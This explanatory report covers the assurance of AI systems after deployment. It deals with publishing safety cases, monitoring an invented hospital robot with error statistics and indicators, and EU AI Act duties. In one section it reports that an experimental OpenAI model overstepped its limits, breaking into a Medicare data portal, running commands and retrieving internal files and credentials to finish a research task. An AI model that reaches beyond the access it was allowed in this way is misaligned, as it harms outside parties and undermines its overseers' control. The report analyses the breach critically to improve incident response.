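Security is the most serious objection to publication. Describing how a company monitors its models or lays out its internal network could help an attacker. The DeepMind reviewers accept that developers may restrict such details. Sharing the details only with assessors reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since attackers can target assessors too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Having assessors work on the developer's hardware, as METR's team now does at Anthropic, seems sensible, although it lets the developer see what they are looking at.

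Gaming is a concern mainly when the tests themselves are shared. If the robot's supplier published all its recorded visits, developers could train on them, perhaps without meaning to. METR recommends keeping some assessment methods out of any kind of tuning, for much the same reason. DeepMind instead released its tests, which lets other researchers examine them but may make them less useful sooner. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the pass threshold and a few examples, and to keep the remaining test items private. The risk of gaming is no reason to withhold the results of completed tests from an assessor.

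Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because the company that wants to keep a secret usually decides what counts as one. In March, METR found the labels on Anthropic's redactions broadly accurate, which suggests that such claims can be fair. The November redactions are more troubling because they covered most of the evidence that mattered. Anthropic's reason also goes beyond profit, since publishing information that would speed up rival developers might increase the risk being assessed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would do this, but METR can, so it would help if assessors could publish their opinion of each redaction, as METR did in March.

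Together, these objections considerably weaken the case for publishing everything, but only slightly weaken the case for showing a trusted assessor everything relevant. The public could still see the structure of the argument, its assumptions and thresholds, and a list of what the company withheld. This division seems roughly right and is close to what the DeepMind reviewers recommend.

It does make the assessor's independence far more important. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But they also depend on the company for access, and a developer that dislikes a review can invite someone else next time. One remedy is for another body to choose the assessor. According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside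 review of the August report but had not done so.

The DeepMind reviewers acknowledge that publishing their criticisms may discourage developers from releasing safety cases at all. This is a risk when disclosure is voluntary, because a company that publishes nothing avoids the long list of faults that DeepMind received after publishing its reasoning. Requiring every developer of comparable systems to publish at least the outline of its case would remove that advantage.

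## The assurance plan after deployment

When a regulator accepts a safety case, the acceptance covers the system as its developers described it. From then on, people on the ward have to keep that description true or notice when it no longer is. According to Kapusta and colleagues, the assurance of a fielded system holds only while the system stays within its scope, it remains effective, and its risks remain acceptable.

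Most of the records the team wrote before deployment therefore create work afterwards. Someone has to monitor each assumption and take responsibility for each residual risk, and each limit of use has to become a rule that staff or software enforce. The duties below are invented examples.

| Record from before deployment | Duty on the ward (invented) | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: every patient wears the right wristband | Ask 50 patients a week for their name and date of birth, and compare the answers with the wristband | Ward manager |
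| Assumption: the three identity checks fail independently | Count the visits on which two checks fail together | Supplier's reliability engineer |
| Residual risk: up to one wrong entry about every 20 days | Review each wrong entry; decide every quarter whether the risk is still acceptable | Medical director |
| Limit of use: no isolation rooms | Make the scheduling system reject visits to those rooms | Hospital's software team |
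| Blind spot: network failures | Send a nurse instead whenever the network fails, until someone has tested the robot in those conditions | Nurse in charge |

Software usually enforces a limit better than a notice does, because a temporary nurse may never read the notice. But the scheduling system needs a list of isolation rooms. During an outbreak the hospital may convert ordinary rooms overnight, so someone has to update the list the same day.

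The owner of a residual risk needs the authority to withdraw the robot. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares the principles for assuring human organisations, software and AI, and finds that some carry over to AI more directly from human organisations than from software. This may help explain worries that accountability erodes when AI enters safety-critical work. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a literature comparison and a workshop where practitioners judged whether the comparison looked right, but naming a person to own the risk takes almost no effort.

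### The ten activities of the maintenance phase

The US defence framework lists ten activities that maintain assurance after deployment. The team writes the protocols for them in the preparation phase, before it assesses anything. Some activities run continuously, some run on a schedule, and the rest start only when a specific event triggers them. Kapusta and colleagues don't specify which records each activity uses, so the last two columns apply their list to the robot.

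| Activity | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor operations | Claims, thresholds and scope | Event log; indicator readings |
| Collect other information | Contact list; accepted residual risks | Complaints, staff feedback, repair notes, changes in the law |
| Review what came in | Logs, complaints, hazard analysis | Dated decision, with reasons, even if it is to do nothing |
| Manage modifications and versions | Configuration baseline; links from components to evidence | Change request and decision; new baseline code |
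| Communicate with stakeholders | Communication protocol | The message and its acknowledgement |
| Reassess the system | Assurance case; reassessment triggers | New test records; updated status of each claim |
| Address emerging risks | Hazard analysis, including dismissed hazards | New hazard entry, with a mitigation or a named person's acceptance |
| Address incidents | Event log, baseline, residual risks | Incident report with cause, harm and correction |
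| Maintain the plan and protocols | Current plan; lessons from incidents and drills | New version of the plan, with reasons |
| Do anything else the plan requires | Schedule of training and servicing | Record of completion |

The review is probably the easiest activity to neglect, because the ward keeps running even if nobody reads the complaints. The framework requires a review "with some frequency" and leaves the interval to the plan. A fixed date and a compulsory entry would at least make a missed review visible.

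Reviewers also need a record of the hazards that the team dismissed and why. Suppose the team considered whether the robot's arrival might startle patients and raise their blood pressure, but dismissed it because the volunteers in the trial stayed calm. If three patients later complain of being woken at night, a reviewer with that record can see that the reason for dismissing the hazard no longer holds.

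Any of these activities can require the team to return to an earlier phase. Reassessment is due at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Kapusta and colleagues leave methods, roles and thresholds to each programme, and say that practical use will require more detail. The missing thresholds would cause problems for the robot within a few months.

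### Four wrong entries in 60,000

In this invented example, the robot takes 500 measurements a day. After 120 days and 60,000 measurements, staff have confirmed that 4 were entered under the wrong patient. The robot went out of service after each error, as the communication protocol requires. Each time, investigators found nothing to repair, and the medical director returned it to service in the same configuration.

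The observed rate is 4/60,000, or 0.67 per 10,000, which is below the claimed limit of 1 per 10,000. But four is a small number, and chance could easily have made it two or seven. If errors are rare and independent, the number of errors X roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(X = k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

Here μ is the average number of errors that a robot with a given error rate would make in 60,000 measurements. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 9.15, the value of μ at which 4 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. The lower bound is about 1.37, the value at which 4 or more would occur only 5% of the time. Dividing both by 6 gives 1.53 and 0.23 errors per 10,000 measurements.

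The limit of 1 lies between these bounds, so the data neither confirm nor refute the claim. A robot exactly at the limit would average 6 wrong entries in 60,000 measurements and make 4 or fewer about 29% of the time.

The team can work out every possible result before the robot starts, and agree on what to do about each.

| Wrong entries in 60,000 | What the bounds show | Agreed action (invented) |
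|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The rate is below the limit | Continue, and review again after another 60,000 |
| 2 to 10 | Neither | Continue only if a nurse confirms the patient's name before each entry; the medical director reviews the case within five working days |
| 11 or more | The rate is above the limit | Withdraw the robot |

Even a clearly good robot will probably end up in the middle row. A robot with half the permitted error rate would reach the top row only about 20% of the time. A bad robot can end up there too, since one with twice the permitted error rate would avoid the bottom row about 35% of the time.

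If the plan doesn't specify the action, people will argue about the calculation after they have seen the result. A manager who wants to keep the robot could add the 30,000 error-free visits from the original trial, which lowers the upper bound to 1.02. If the manager then excludes one wrong entry because a nurse corrected it within a minute, the bound falls to 0.86 and the claim appears to be confirmed. A nurse who distrusts the robot could reply that three of the four errors came in the last 15,000 measurements, a rate of 2 per 10,000. All these calculations are arithmetically correct, so the plan has to define a wrong entry and specify which data to combine. It also has to fix the review dates, because a team that recalculates every day and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

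The plan also has to specify who bears the burden of proof. One could argue for continuing to use the robot unchanged, since its observed error rate is below the limit and the nurses who would replace it also make mistakes. If nurses misfile 3 measurements in 10,000, withdrawing the robot would probably increase the number of wrong entries. But the hospital accepted the robot because of a claim that the new data don't support. Having a nurse confirm each name seems a reasonable compromise, because it limits the harm while the hospital collects more evidence.

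If errors continued at the same rate, the upper bound would take about 255,000 measurements, or nearly 17 months, to fall below 1 per 10,000. Forty hospitals with identical robots could collect that many in about 13 days, but combining their results could obscure one ward where the robot does much worse.

All of this assumes that staff find every error. If they notice only half, the true count is about 8 and the rate is 1.33 per 10,000. An audit comparing recordings with patients' files would help, but it would have to cover tens of thousands of visits to find more than a few errors.

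### Indicators that give earlier warning

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to define safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. The robot's uptime would be a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depended on it.

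The best indicators count events that happen more often than the harm. In the earlier hypothetical example, three identity checks each fail once in 100 visits, and the robot misfiles a measurement only if all three fail. If the checks are independent, exactly two should fail together about 18 times in 60,000 visits, or about once a week. If the supplier's engineer counts ten of these double failures in the first week, the checks are very unlikely to be independent, and the hospital can act before the robot has misfiled anything.

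The team could also get this warning from the four wrong entries, but much later. If the three checks were independent, the robot should make about 0.06 wrong entries in 60,000 visits, and the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 2 million. The four errors are therefore overwhelming evidence against the argument that the checks fail independently, even though the team can't tell from them whether the robot meets its limit of 1 per 10,000. The team should reopen that argument straight away, but it wouldn't see the need to if it compared the errors only with the limit.

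Counts that depend on staff reports need more caution. Since a confirmed error takes the robot out of service, a busy nurse has a reason to correct the file without reporting the error. A fall in reports could mean that the robot has improved or that nurses are reporting fewer of its errors.

### Logs and incident reports in EU law

Four articles of the EU's AI Act cover the period after deployment. They apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they take effect with the other high-risk duties, on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

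Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems, so the robot's supplier would have to choose its own. A useful entry would contain the time, the ward, the baseline code, the result of each identity check, the file the robot wrote to, and any later correction. The robot also needs to log successful visits, because the failure rate can't be calculated without them.

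Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months. That is long enough for the 120-day review but not for the 17 months of data that might settle the claim. If privacy rules require the hospital to delete individual entries, it can keep the daily totals of visits, errors and failed checks.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically for as long as the system is in use, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The provider must follow a plan that forms part of the technical file. But the Article sets no thresholds, so a provider could comply and still have no rule for what to do about four errors.

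Article 73 covers serious incidents, including those that lead directly or indirectly to death or to serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware, so a hospital that waits a week before calling its supplier may use up about half of the 15 days. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, even to fix the fault.

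The robot's four wrong entries would probably not count as serious incidents if staff corrected them before anyone treated the wrong patient. If the robot is a medical device, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries. The hospital and supplier therefore need their own rule for errors that hurt nobody.

### Safety cases updated from live data

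Some researchers want to connect the indicators directly to the safety case. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that builds the case from risk assessments, then updates it with results from testing and monitoring. They contrast this with fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a safety argument changes little until the next design change or certification.

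For the robot, a program could read the log every night and count the visits on which two identity checks failed. If the count crossed its threshold, the program would mark the independence claim as doubtful, follow the links up to the claim about mistaken identity, mark that as doubtful too, and alert a named engineer. The program should probably not restore claims, because that requires judging whether someone has found the cause.

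The program can only use what the system can measure. When the robot identifies the wrong patient, it files the measurement without detecting the mistake. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no stable correct answer to compare with, so developers compare them with human performance or rely on proxies. Another company may also update the underlying model without notice, and the program would then attach new data to a claim about the old version. If nobody has thought of a danger, there will be no claim about it and therefore no indicator for it.

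False alarms become a problem as the number of indicators grows. Suppose each of the 58 risks that MITRE's team found has one indicator, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. If the alarms are independent, a hospital will average about three false alarms a month and have at least one in 95% of months. Forty hospitals will average about 116 a month in total. A 0.1% chance would reduce that total to two or three, but the less sensitive indicators would miss more real problems. Engineers tired of alarms may also make indicators less sensitive one by one, so each change to a threshold needs a recorded reason and someone's approval.

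Different hospitals also have different maps, cameras and software versions, so one safety case for the product becomes 40 related ones. Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI system that evaluates government tenders. One case study can show that people can write such a safety case, but not that they can keep hundreds up to date.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. The model was an experimental one that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria.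 When it had trouble finding the figures, it gained non-public access to the portal, ran commands, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

OpenAI says its models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. That was a limit on use, but the model was still able to reach and enter the non-public part of the portal.

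Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after reviewing billions of past runs | Up to 54 days |
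| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have been told | 4 days |

OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 of these 92 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and the company's statement, OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the breach and for its response.

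The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but the statement OpenAI published on 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone relying on the email would have had less reason to replace those credentials.

A two-stage protocol would have helped most. OpenAI could have sent a short warning within 24 hours of finding credible evidence, listing what it didn't yet know, and followed it with a full report and prompt corrections. Article 73 of the AI Act similarly allows an incomplete first report so that reporting isn't delayed.

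The choice of channel also caused delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability" that its model had identified. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox once a day. OpenAI would have been harder to overlook if it had telephoned and said first that an AI agent had already entered the portal. If the protocol had required a human reply within a day, OpenAI would also have known to try someone else when none came. Bot Mutiny cites a *Guardian* report that the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

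These changes could have removed most of the delay after 12 August, but not the 54 days before it, when OpenAI did not know what its model had done. Only earlier monitoring, such as an alert whenever a model runs commands on someone else's server, could have shortened that period.

The communication protocol for the robot would not have covered this case either. It connects a supplier with its customer, whereas Services Australia was a bystander with no contract and no reason to expect a message. A developer whose agents can reach the internet therefore needs a default contact in each country, such as the cyber security agency, to notify when those agents affect an outside party. It also needs an assurance plan that starts before deployment. The model that entered the portal was never meant for release, so a plan that began monitoring at release would have missed it. Article 73 would not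 have applied, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market.

Some events were hard to classify. The same review found that OpenAI's agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and the company says it is unclear how much of the information in it should have been accessible. If a protocol required notice only of confirmed breaches, the developer would decide such cases alone. It would be better for the developer to report them to the system's owner as uncertain, because the owner knows the access rules.

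Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The statement Gibson quotes mentions additional network restrictions and expanded monitoring. These address the right weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell from them how soon OpenAI would notice a similar breach today.

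### Handing over and retiring a system

If the robot's supplier sells the product line to another company, the buyer gets the software and the customer list, but the engineer who knew why the matching threshold is 0.93 may have left. The safety desk's telephone number may stop working, and the key used to sign updates may belong to a company that no longer exists.

The plan should require a reassessment when the owner changes, even if the robot stays the same. The new owner has to accept or refuse each residual risk individually, take over the open incidents, and confirm who now receives each type of message. The outgoing owner should keep its duties until the new owner has accepted them in writing.

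A rehearsal would test the handover better than a signature. The hospital could give the new supplier's engineers an account of an old incident with the conclusion removed, and ask them to find the baseline, the affected evidence and the people to call. If they can't do this from the records, they should find out while the previous engineers can still be reached.

A supplier can also go out of business without a successor. The robot would keep working, but nobody would fix security flaws or investigate errors. The hospital should decide beforehand how long it would run an unsupported robot and under what restrictions. Otherwise it will make that decision when it has no replacement and therefore a strong incentive to keep using the robot.

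When the hospital retires the robot, it has to cancel the robot's access to the medical records, remove it from the schedule, and erase the patient data stored on it. An attacker could use a forgotten account to write in patients' files. The hospital keeps the assurance records after the robot's retirement for as long as the law and its own needs require.

The robot's mistakes also remain after it is taken out of service. At 500 measurements a day for 12 years, an error rate of 0.67 per 10,000 would produce about 146 wrong entries, and some may still be in the wrong patients' files. Someone must still be responsible for correcting them.

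Robbins and colleagues list reusable knowledge as one output of the assurance process, and MITRE's laboratory keeps a searchable knowledge base where users can find similar past investigations. The hospital could contribute a short final report on which assumptions failed, which indicators gave useful warnings, and which indicators never changed anyone's decision. The team that buys the next robot would probably learn more from this report than from the original technical file.

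### The resources this work takes

These duties all need staff, but there is little public evidence on how many. In March 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) published findings from pilots with MITRE on AI assurance in biomedical research. Developing and maintaining AI systems took so many resources that the researchers could not easily scale up the work. Without clear shared guidance, they often built their own tools and spent a lot of time on material that was costly, repetitive or poorly suited to their work.

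NIH and MITRE recommend a shared laboratory that would produce playbooks, benchmarks and testing methods for the whole research community. This makes sense where many teams are separately solving the same problem. But MITRE already runs such a laboratory, so it has an interest in this recommendation, and NIH's summary doesn't include costs, staff numbers or hours. The pilots also involved research projects, so a hospital with a robot in daily service may need a different mix of skills.

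A rough calculation with invented figures suggests how much time monitoring the robot could take. Checking each of 58 indicators for half an hour a month would take 29 hours, and three false alarms at four hours each would add 12. The monthly total of 41 hours is about a quarter of a full-time job, not counting time spent on real incidents, software updates or changes to the ward. A hospital that can't spare this much time should keep only the indicators whose results would change what it does, and record which ones it dropped and why.
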